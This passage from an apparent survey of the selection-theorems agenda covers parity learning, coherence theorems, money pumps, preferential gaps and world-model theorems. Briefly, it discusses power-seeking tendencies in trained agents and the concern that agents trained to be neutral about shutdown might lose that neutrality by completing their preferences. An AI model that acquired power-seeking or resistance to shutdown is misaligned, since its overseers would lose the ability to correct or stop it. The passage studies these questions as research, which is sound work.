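The same problem is easy for a different kind of algorithm. *The subset parity learning problem* explains how to use undergraduate algebra to recover the hidden subset from examples. With strings of three digits, for instance, if 010 has the label 0, the second position is not in the subset. If 110 has the label 1, exactly one of the first two positions is in the subset, so it must be the first. If 011 has the label 1, the third position is in the subset too. Each example gives one equation, and a computer can solve hundreds of them almost instantly.

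The examples therefore contain all the information needed for a perfect answer, and a large enough network can represent that answer, but gradient descent does not find it in any practical amount of time. A theorem that uses optimal behaviour to predict what a network will learn gives the wrong prediction here.

### Theorems that do not assume an optimum

One reply is that selection theorems describe the limit of strong selection, as DragonGod had hoped. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that such limits can be informative about training that stops early. They expected that, under fairly mild conditions, a procedure that gradually approaches one with a power-seeking tendency would acquire the tendency after some finite number of steps. Their example was value iteration, a standard method that eventually finds an optimal policy by repeatedly improving its estimates. They did not prove the conjecture,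 and it puts no bound on the number of steps, which for subset parity could exceed the length of any training run.

Parity also counts against DragonGod's suggestion, in his review of johnswentworth's founding post, that only an optimisation process's objective, power and available designs matter. Gradient descent and an algebraic method could search the same set of parity rules for the one that fits the examples, but only the algebraic method would succeed in practice. DragonGod could answer that the algebraic method is more powerful on this problem. But power would then depend on how each method searches, which is the detail he wanted to leave out.

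Wentworth's interest in broad optima is a better answer, because he had assumed from the start that a search needs useful designs along the way. But if the commenter is right, a theorem about breadth would have to measure how wide a basin's connections to the rest of the landscape are, since the time needed to reach the basin depends mostly on that. A broad basin is of little help if the only way in is narrow, and a small chunk of learning has a much wider entrance than a large one. The argument also suggests a different kind of selection theorem, about a solution's history as well as its final performance, which would show that trained networks consist largely of parts that were useful when the network first learned them.

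Other theorems, including some about world models, avoid the dispute by assuming only that an agent's regret is small. They need no account of how training works, because researchers can test the assumption by comparing a finished agent's performance with the best achievable. A network that fails to learn parity does not satisfy the assumption, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. Testing is harder when nobody knows the best achievable score, or when the theorem requires good performance on many tasks and engineers have measured only a few.

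## The dispute over coherence theorems, 2021–2024

Coherence theorems seem to assume less about training than theorems about optimal policies do. They require only that the agent avoid strategies that leave it worse off by its own standards, not that it find the best strategy for a given reward. Wentworth used them as his leading example of a selection theorem, and by 2023 researchers were arguing about whether any coherence theorems exist.

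### What the theorems assume and conclude

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates the idea with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will keep paying for taxis and end up where they started. No utility function fits circular preferences. The general claim is that an agent without consistent preferences must be following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.

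The full conclusion is that the agent acts as if it gave each outcome a number, weighted the numbers by probability and chose the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this is possible exactly when the agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
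- Independence: if X is better than Y, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Theorems of this kind neglect internal state, and they often need something that works like money. In his 2021 exchange with Shah, Wentworth called such hidden assumptions the main reason the theorems fail for real agents.

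### Committees instead of single agents

He had already proposed a way to handle internal state in *Why Subagents?* (2019). An agent might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Its preferences are incomplete rather than indifferent, since an indifferent agent would swap freely in both directions. It therefore has no ordinary utility function, but it still never pays for a series of trades that returns it to the pizza it started with.

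A committee of two would behave like this if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and each had a veto. If each member scores a pizza 1 when it has their topping and 0 when it doesn't, plain is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1), and a pizza with both is (1, 1). The committee accepts only Pareto improvements, which are swaps that raise at least one score and lower neither. It will therefore go from plain to either topping and then to both, but never from pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, though it may need more than two members.

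Internal state naturally produces such preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Treating "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states removes the contradiction. The traveller can never move directly from one to the other, so has no preference between them. A financial market has a similar hidden variable, the distribution of wealth among its traders. Two markets with identical prices may respond differently to the same offer because different people hold the money.

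Wentworth concluded that a market generally has no single utility function, although a market of Kelly bettors is an exception. He said economists already called this the nonexistence of a representative agent. A reader who searched the economics literature found no result general enough to establish Wentworth's claim, and another commenter described his version as original.

The argument covers only choices without uncertainty, and Wentworth left the extension to probabilities as a conjecture. It also concerns only behaviour, and one reader thought that people who describe the mind as a set of subagents mean more than that its preferences are incomplete. Wentworth guessed that evolution would favour real committees, because a committee still avoids waste after one member is altered, while altering some other design usually introduces waste.

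### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* had identified a more basic difficulty. If utility can depend on anything at all, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so the conclusion of a coherence theorem rules out no behaviour. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. Similarly, the taxi passenger may simply value each ride.

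Shah's remedy was to add an assumption about what the agent cares about, for example that it doesn't value some resource, such as money, for its own sake. A passenger who wants money only for what it can buy, and doesn't enjoy taxis, really is wasting it by going in circles.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence still pushes advanced AI towards consistently acting to make certain outcomes more likely. Such a push could exist without a theorem that guarantees the result, but someone would have to identify its cause and measure its strength.

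### "There are no coherence theorems"

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*, where he argued that even if the conclusion meant something, nobody had proved it. He compared the results that people cite as coherence theorems with the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy.

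| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility | They do not concern dominated strategies |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
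| Dutch book arguments | Someone can sell an agent a set of bets that guarantees a loss if its beliefs break the laws of probability or it updates them in the wrong way | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

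Completeness is a substantive assumption, because an agent can lack a preference between two options even though it always has to choose something. Thornley illustrated this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. A person might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither if a dollar were added to the egg. If the person were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley called a lack of preference that persists in this way a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

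A commenter replied that a theorem does exist if completeness and transitivity are assumed, and Thornley agreed. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just omitted some assumptions, as people do when they put mathematics into English. Thornley's title is therefore stronger than his finding. But completeness is the assumption most in doubt for future AI systems, so omitting it made the theorems seem to apply much more widely than they do.

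### The money pump

The remaining way to defend completeness is a money-pump argument, which relies on a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to defend the axioms as requirements of rationality.

The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), but has a preferential gap between each of them and the album (B).

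1. The agent owns A, and a trader offers B for it. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A− for B. Again the agent may accept.

It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both by refusing to trade. Thornley noted that the agent's preferences never forced it to accept either offer, and proposed that it avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down A for B must refuse A−, which is worse than A, and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

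The rule never forces the agent to take something it likes less, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out in advance what it will do later. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between C and D. The rule forbids C because C is worse than A, which is a problem only if D is worse than C. But then D is also worse than A, and an agent that could see both options coming would have kept A. Thornley argued that if an agent loses out because it lacks this knowledge or foresight, the fault need not lie in its preferences.

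The rule leaves the agent's preferences incomplete. An agent that has not turned down A may still choose either B or A−. One critic thought such an agent would gradually complete its preferences, since every decision restricts later ones. That could happen in a long series of connected choices, but the restrictions depend on what the agent has turned down and do not apply to unrelated decisions.

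Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences either. A simple money pump works against strict preferences that run in a circle, like the taxi passenger's, but forbidding such circles is a weaker requirement than transitivity.

### Contracts that complete preferences

Wentworth's 2019 argument had supported Thornley's conclusion, since the committees it described have incomplete preferences and avoid going in circles. But in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell wrote that the researcher Nate Soares had changed Wentworth's mind. They now argued that agents with incomplete preferences do better by committing in advance to a more complete set of preferences.

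Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps for safety prompted them to write it up. A later paper, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), describes the aim as training agents to be neutral about when people shut them down. If capable agents tend to close their preferential gaps, that neutrality might not last.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a two-member committee that shares a pizza, and they name the members after themselves. Both members like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

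| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so their committee can get stuck with mushroom. They could agree to give up these two vetoes.

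Whether this helps both depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that out of 100 meals, they can swap mushroom for anchovy in 10 and anchovy for pepperoni in another 30. If both give up their vetoes completely, David gains 2 points in each of the 10 meals and loses 1 point in each of the 30, so he ends up 10 points worse off. They therefore make the contract partly random. John always gives up his veto, and a random draw when they sign decides whether David gives up his, with a one in three chance that he does. On average, 10 meals change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. The amount of anchovy stays the same, 10 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni, and each person expects to gain 10 points.

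The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, provided the relevant trades can occur. Wentworth and Lorell called this pattern of preferences strong incompleteness. They also argued that preferences without it can be described by a utility function. An agent free to make commitments would therefore keep making them until its preferences could be described this way.

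They named several weaknesses themselves. John and David must expect the same offers, or they may not find a contract that both like. They must also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, because otherwise they might accept anchovy in the hope of swapping it for something better. The commitments might have to change as new information arrives. The contract in the example must be binding, since two times out of three John gives up his veto and gets nothing in return.

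Another reader pointed out that some choices are irreversible. If two people are dying on an island and a boat can take only one of them, neither can agree to die now in exchange for a better deal later. The contract can't balance this choice with a trade in the other direction, so bargaining may fail.

Thornley's main objection, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, was that the committee follows an unusually poor rule. It accepts a trade only if it prefers the new option to what it has. This keeps the committee from ending up with A−, but also makes it refuse to swap A for B when it could later exchange B for something better than A. An agent that looks ahead can make both trades without completing its preferences. If the committee can't foresee the second offer, it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change.

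Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of this, suggesting that a far-sighted designer, evolution or gradient descent might shape the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepted that this could happen, but said it was no longer an argument that agents will complete their own preferences. He added that human designers could choose to leave the gaps in place.

Even a far-sighted designer does not always benefit from completing an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and one of them will later lead to an offer of an improved version of the other. If A and B are equally likely to lead to the offer, the agent misses the improvement half the time whether it always picks A, always picks B or picks at random. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the designer can make the agent always pick the likelier option, so that it misses the improvement only 40% of the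 time. An agent that foresees the offers can get the improvement every time and still have incomplete preferences.

### The toy coherence theorem

In August 2024 Wentworth and Lorell tried an approach without traders or money pumps in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. An agent moves through a series of states, each action has a deterministic result, and only the final state has value. The theorem identifies behaviour that cannot be optimal for any assignment of values to the final states, except one that values them all equally.

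For example, suppose an agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and from either can go to room A or room B, where it stays. It goes to A from the front door but to B from the side door. If both choices are optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so the two are equal. When inconsistencies like this link all the final states, directly or through others, all the values must be equal. Every policy is then optimal, and the agent's behaviour gives no sign that it is trying to reach any particular end. For policies without such a chain, the theorem guarantees that some set of values that are not all equal makes them optimal.

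The result also holds when choices are only approximately optimal. If each choice is within 1 point of the best available, the values of the two rooms can differ by at most 1 point. The common complaint that coherence theorems require exact optimality therefore does not apply to it.

This partly answers Shah. The twitching robot maximises utility only if the twitches themselves have value, and the theorem assumes that nothing before the end has value. An agent that behaves incoherently in this sense must be pursuing mostly short-range goals, if it has goals at all. In a 2024 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth called the theorem the best current illustration of how coherence theorems should work.

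Whether an agent's choices are inconsistent depends on what counts as a state. An agent that values walking straight ahead might end up at A if it enters by the front door and at B if it enters by the side. If the final state includes a record of the route, "A from the front" and "A from the side" are different states, and the inconsistency disappears. Commenters on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* noted that the theorem rules nothing out in that case, or when the agent always starts in the same place and only one route leads to each ending. Wentworth replied that the theorem has content when there is a lot of "empty space" between a choice and the outcome that matters.

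The theorem does not settle the dispute about completeness. Suppose an agent with Thornley's preferences takes A over B at one door and B over A at another, and does the same with A− and B. The theorem then requires A, A− and B to have equal values, even if the agent would always take A over A−. It is right that no unequal values explain these choices, but Thornley had already said that such an agent isn't a utility maximiser. The theorem does not show that the agent loses anything by its own standards. Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, but in this setting the agent has no memory apart from the state. The theorem also does not cover uncertainty about the current state, so it cannot derive the probabilities that earlier coherence theorems provide.

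### What selection against losses can establish

Selection removes agents according to its own measure of loss, whatever the agents prefer. The taxi passenger loses money in a market even if the passenger loves taxis. This provides the kind of outside assumption that Shah asked for, and it makes plausible the weaker conclusion that if a process punishes waste of some resource, and the same opportunities for waste recur, the surviving agents will tend not to waste it in those situations. Wentworth expected developers to train AI systems to be efficient with the resources that people care about, because such efficiency is easy to measure. A later commenter on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* was willing to accept a similar premise, that companies already train AIs to bring about particular outcomes, but stressed that it is an addition to the coherence argument.

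This falls well short of a utility function over everything. If the egg and the album sell for the same price, there is no reason for a market to remove someone who can't rank them. Selection would tend to close that gap in preferences only if it regularly led to losses, which it need not do in an agent that plans ahead. Training might close it anyway for other reasons, and Thornley said he was still working out whether gradient descent would.

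Researchers can also test an AI model's coherence without assuming that selection produced it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes three kinds of test: whether a bookmaker could exploit the model's probabilities, whether its purchases under different budgets fit some utility function, and whether its investments fit both probabilities and a utility function. These tests would expose many inconsistencies, but the paper warns that a model could pass while its beliefs and its utility function are both "terrible". For example, a model that gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is coherent, but it will lose money steadily to anyone who bets on tails at its odds.

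## Theorems that capable agents must model their environment, 2021–2026

Another group of theorems connects an agent's success to the accuracy of its world model, which coherence alone does not guarantee. These theorems are closer to what Wentworth asked for because they assume good performance, which selection can enforce, and derive something about the information an agent must have. Researchers outside his circle proved most of them.

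### Repairing the good regulator theorem

The idea is much older than the agenda. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that more than 1,700 works have cited the paper, but calls the paper's claims misleading.

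Wentworth went through the proof in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), which he posted several months before he proposed the agenda. In the proof, the best regulator is the one that minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. Suppose a system spends half its time in each of two states. In one state the outcome is always A, and in the other the regulator can choose between A and B. If it chooses by tossing a coin, A happens 75% of the time and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If it always chooses A, the entropy is zero. The best regulator therefore never varies the outcome within a state, and the simplest such regulator doesn't vary its action either. The state of the system then determines the action, which is all that "model" means in the proof.

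By this standard, a regulator counts as a model even if it copies its input to its output or does the same thing in every state. The proof also lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so it never has to infer it. Wentworth first changed the setting so that the regulator sees only some data and maximises expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state from the data and used only those probabilities. But like the Kelly result, this concerns only behaviour. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) acknowledges that the original theorem, Wentworth's repair and its own version establish nothing about internal structure.

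Wentworth added an information bottleneck in what people now call the Gooder Regulator theorem. Data arrive in two rounds, and the regulator has to store information from the first round until the second. The second round determines which decision it faces.

For example, a forecaster studies the sky each morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who has to make a decision that evening. If the colleague only decides whether to pack an umbrella, which is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 50%, the note can be a single "yes" or "no". If the colleague may also have to decide whether to cancel a concert, which is worthwhile above 70%, the note must also distinguish a 60% chance from an 80% chance. If decisions can arise at every possible threshold, it must distinguish every probability. But dark clouds on one morning and falling air pressure on another may both imply a 60% chance. The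 shortest adequate note doesn't record which of them the forecaster saw, because no decision depends on it.

The stored information is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over the system's state, given the first round of data. It might take the form of percentages, odds or code words. Wentworth's proof needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
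- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without deciding worse.
- The later information can pose enough different problems that any two distributions call for different decisions in at least one of them.

This goes beyond the Kelly result because it determines what the agent's memory contains. It still assumes that the agent has a separate memory, which is part of what Wentworth wanted to derive. One reader took the theorem to show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments. That follows only if the networks meet the theorem's conditions, and a large network with spare capacity may store far more than it needs. The theorem also guarantees nothing about a regulator that is only nearly optimal.

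### Causal models and changing environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), both at Google DeepMind, allowed for imperfect agents in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They concluded that to keep performing well when its environment changes, an agent must have a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly.

A medical example shows why correlations are not enough. Half the people in a region have a disease. Of these, 90% have a rash, compared with 10% of everyone else. These figures are the same whether the disease causes the rash or the rash causes the disease, and a doctor who sees only ordinary patients can ignore the difference. But in a ward where everyone has used a cream that removes the rash, half the patients still have the disease if the disease causes the rash, and only 10% do if the rash causes the disease. A doctor who must refer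 anyone with more than a 30% chance of disease should refer everybody in the first case and nobody in the second.

The proof uses such decisions to infer the causal model. Suppose some patients have used the cream and the rest have had a vaccine that always prevents the disease. The doctor knows the proportions but can't examine anyone. If the doctor starts referring patients when the share of cream users passes 60%, the chance of disease among cream users must be 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Anyone who knows the 30% threshold can infer from the referrals alone that removing the rash leaves the disease in place. Richens and Everitt's algorithm tries many mixtures of changes, finds the points where the best decision switches, and calculates the causal model from them.

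In the formal setting, the agent makes a single decision after observing some of the variables. The decision does not affect the variables, but the agent's utility depends on both the decision and the variables. The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or flipping it. The agent knows which change has occurred, and it must cope with all such changes and all random mixtures of them. At least one change must also alter which decision is best.

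For almost all tasks of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions determine the causal model of everything that influences utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent has a small regret, the error in each of the model's probabilities grows in proportion to that regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

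They tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two binary hidden variables. They measured how its errors depended on the agent's regret and compared them with the errors from random guessing.

The theorem covers tasks such as forecasting and diagnosis, but not most games or robotics, where an agent's actions change its environment. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up, "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation". Mediation is the technical term for decisions that take effect through the environment.

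### What an agent's choices between goals reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act repeatedly and can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here means a good approximation of the transition probabilities.

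A goal can consist of several steps in order, and the number of steps is its depth. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its regret.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two ways of meeting a goal. For example, a robot might have a button that turns on a green light 70% of the time, a probability the observer doesn't know. The robot can succeed either by raising its left arm and then getting the green light at most k times in 10 presses, or by raising its right arm and then getting it more than k times. Its first movement commits it to one of these options. The observer repeats the offer with different values of k.

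| k | Chance of at most k green lights | Chance of more than k | Optimal robot raises | Robot with δ = 0.5 may raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right arm | Right arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right arm | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left arm | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left arm | Left arm |

The optimal robot switches arms at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from 7 and divides by the number of presses, 10, to estimate the probability as 0.65. With 100 presses, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. Even a robot that achieves only half the best possible chance of success has to switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices still give a rough estimate of the probability.

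If p is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each button press adds two steps to the depth, so a goal with 50 presses has depth 101. For a transition with p = 0.5, the bound is as follows.

| Regret δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 (no information) | 0.22 | 0.07 |

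An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate must therefore still have accurate information about its environment, provided it maintains that rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at δ = 0.1 and depth 1,001 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability, so such an agent need not know that the event can happen. This matters for safety because many serious accidents are rare.

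The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. To turn on a green light with a single press, a robot needs to know which button is best, but not how good it is. It should press the left button whether the left and right buttons work 90% and 20% of the time or 60% and 50%. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices put no limits on any transition probability. In their construction, every action has the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

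#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices between goals.

With 500 steps of experience, raising the maximum number of repetitions in the algorithm's goals from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.155. With 10,000 steps, the same increase reduced it from 0.066 to 0.031. Each action had at most five possible results, so their probabilities averaged at least 0.2. Compared with that average, an error of 0.031 is fairly good and one of 0.171 is poor.

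All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The reconstruction still worked when their average regret was low, and its error shrank as goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, because real agents also fail at some tasks. But the agents had explicit world models and used them to plan, so the experiment shows only that the algorithm can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone. It does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one through training.

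#### What it means to contain a model

In the theorem, an agent contains a world model if someone could reconstruct one from its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A giant table listing the right first action for every goal would meet this definition, even though it would contain nothing resembling a simulation of the world. The agent structure problem therefore remains open. Interpretability researchers can conclude that a competent network's internal activity contains the information needed to reconstruct a world model, since that activity produces the choices, but not that the information is in a readable form.

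The theorem avoids one weakness of the coherence theorems, which can assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random, regardless of what the world is like. The probabilities that this theorem reconstructs must match the real environment.

Pursuing new goals also requires less knowledge than coping with new environments. If two variables change together at each step, an agent can plan from the transition probabilities without knowing which variable causes the other to change. It needs to know this only if someone may intervene on one of them. But the 2024 theorem reaches its stronger conclusion by assuming more. In a footnote about interpretability methods, Richens and colleagues warn of circular reasoning, because assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". The theorem is still useful because researchers can measure performance under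 changed conditions more easily than they can recognise a causal model inside a network.

### Models in the eye of the observer

Artificial life researchers, who build simple simulated creatures, have many examples of agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconciled these examples with the good regulator idea by changing what it means to have a model.

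They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in discrete steps, without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states, such as those in which a room is at a comfortable temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is some collection of these good states that the system never leaves once inside.

An observer can interpret a thermostat as having beliefs about a room's temperature. In this example, the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 22. The system can then stay forever within six combined states, with the heater on at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, or off at 20, 21 or 22. The observer can therefore say that when the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. Each sensor reading changes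 the beliefs in a way that is logically consistent with how the room works, although they may lose detail. For example, the temperature must be exactly 19 when the heater switches on, but the observer still assigns the thermostat the belief "19, 20 or 21".

Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always interpret a good regulator in this way, and that any agent with such an interpretation is a good regulator. The theorem holds even if the agent can't see the whole environment, and it also applies to organisms that regulate their own bodies. It even applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. They don't yet have a measure of how far a given system is from this trivial case.

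This supports Charlie Steiner's view that the choice of model depends partly on the person doing the modelling. That person decides where the agent ends, what counts as good, and which collection of states to use, and different decisions lead to different beliefs. The theorem alone can't make the distinction Wentworth wanted between *E. coli* and a rock, because a rock that holds a door open is a good regulator.

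### Memory and hidden states

In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University returned to properties of the agent itself. He called his results selection theorems and cited Wentworth's proposal. He replaced the assumption of competence at every goal with one of low average regret over a specified set of tests, and allowed agents that act partly at random.

His basic step concerns a bet. Take an event with an 80% chance, and an agent that bets on it 80% of the time and against it 20% of the time. The agent wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of its bets. Always betting on the event would win 80%, so the agent's regret is 1 − 0.68/0.8, or 15%. In general,

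regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

where w is the share of bets placed the wrong way and m is the distance of the event's chance from one half. At 80%, the regret is three quarters of w, so an agent with a regret of 3% places 4% of its bets wrongly. If the event has a 51% chance, however, an agent can bet the wrong way every time with a regret of less than 4%. Low regret therefore forces an agent to know about clear differences but not about near coin flips.

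When the agent sees the whole state, this leads to a version of the 2025 theorem. One part of the error bound shrinks as goals get longer, but another part, proportional to the average regret, does not. The weaker assumption therefore gives a weaker bound, since Richens and colleagues' bound goes to zero as goals get longer for any fixed regret below 1.

Richens and colleagues had left open what happens when part of the state is hidden. In that case the transition probabilities may be impossible to recover, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Nayebi asked instead what the agent must remember. A robot might be in one of two identical-looking corridors, one of which leads to a charger 80% of the time and the other 20%. If its memory doesn't record which way it came, it must bet the same way in both. If it always bets on finding the charger, it has no regret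 in the first corridor and a regret of 75% in the second. If both corridors are equally common, its average regret is 37.5%, and no other way of betting does better. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the corridors.

Nayebi's result resembles the Gooder Regulator theorem in that the agent receives information first and a question later, but it doesn't require the agent to decide optimally or to store as little as possible. Without the storage condition, Nayebi can prove which distinctions the agent's memory must preserve, but not that it preserves nothing else.

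Simple bets reveal only part of what an agent knows, because it should bet the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. Nayebi therefore also considered offers to swap the bet for a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers a 70% ticket to the 60% bet but not to the 90% bet shows that it distinguishes the two events. With ten evenly spaced tickets and no regret, the typical error in the probabilities inferred from its choices is at most 0.05.

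Even a perfect agent can't learn some causal facts. If the recovery rate is 50% with or without a drug, the drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure some people and harm equally many others. The two cases have the same transition probabilities, so choices based on those probabilities can't show what would have happened to a particular patient had they been treated differently.

Nayebi also derived results on subjects that Wentworth had hoped to explain. If two agents have low regret on the same tests and neither stores unnecessary distinctions, their memories contain the same information up to relabelling. This is a limited form of the convergence that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Another result concerns "informational modularity". If the tests fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that each group requires. The memory need not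 store each group's distinctions in a separate part, so the result is much weaker than the theorem that McDougall, Bushnaq and their colleagues were looking for.

These results all depend on the tests, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A network might perform very well on a company's evaluations and still lack information about any situation those evaluations leave out.

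### Are these results only about toys?

One could object that theorems like these hold only in small, tidy worlds. The assumptions and experiments compare as follows.

| Result | Environment | What the agent must do | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooder Regulator | One decision after two rounds of data | Decide optimally and store as little as possible | None |
| Richens and Everitt | A finite causal model that the decision doesn't affect | Have low regret after all local changes and mixtures of them | 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables |
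| Richens and colleagues | Finite, fixed and fully visible, with every state reachable from every other | Reach a set fraction of the best success rate on all goals up to some depth | One type of random environment, with 20 states and 5 actions |
| Virgo and colleagues | Deterministic, in discrete steps | Stay within the good set indefinitely | None |
| Nayebi | Finite, with hidden states allowed | Have low average regret on specified tests | None in the main text |

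The small size of the experiments does not limit the theorems, because a proof that covers every finite environment also covers very large ones. But small experiments provide limited evidence about whether real agents meet the assumptions and whether the methods for extracting a model would work on those agents.

Checking an agent's competence on every relevant goal and writing down the resulting model both quickly become hard as the environment grows. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and estimating each with 50 repetitions takes about 100,000 different goals. A screen of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has about 10^30 possible states, which makes both tasks impossible. Nayebi's use of averages helps with checking competence, because researchers can estimate an average from a random sample of tests, provided they know the best achievable score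 on each.

Some of the other assumptions fail outside the laboratory at any scale. One is that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible events. But a robot can break a vase or destroy itself, and the most serious AI accidents would also be irreversible. Richens and colleagues acknowledged that their proof covers only fully observed environments. Nayebi's memory theorem relaxes that requirement, but its conclusion is correspondingly weaker. He cites three other extensions from 2026, by Khetarpal and colleagues, Harwood and colleagues, and Cifuentes, which he says still deal with fully observed environments or goals.

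### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

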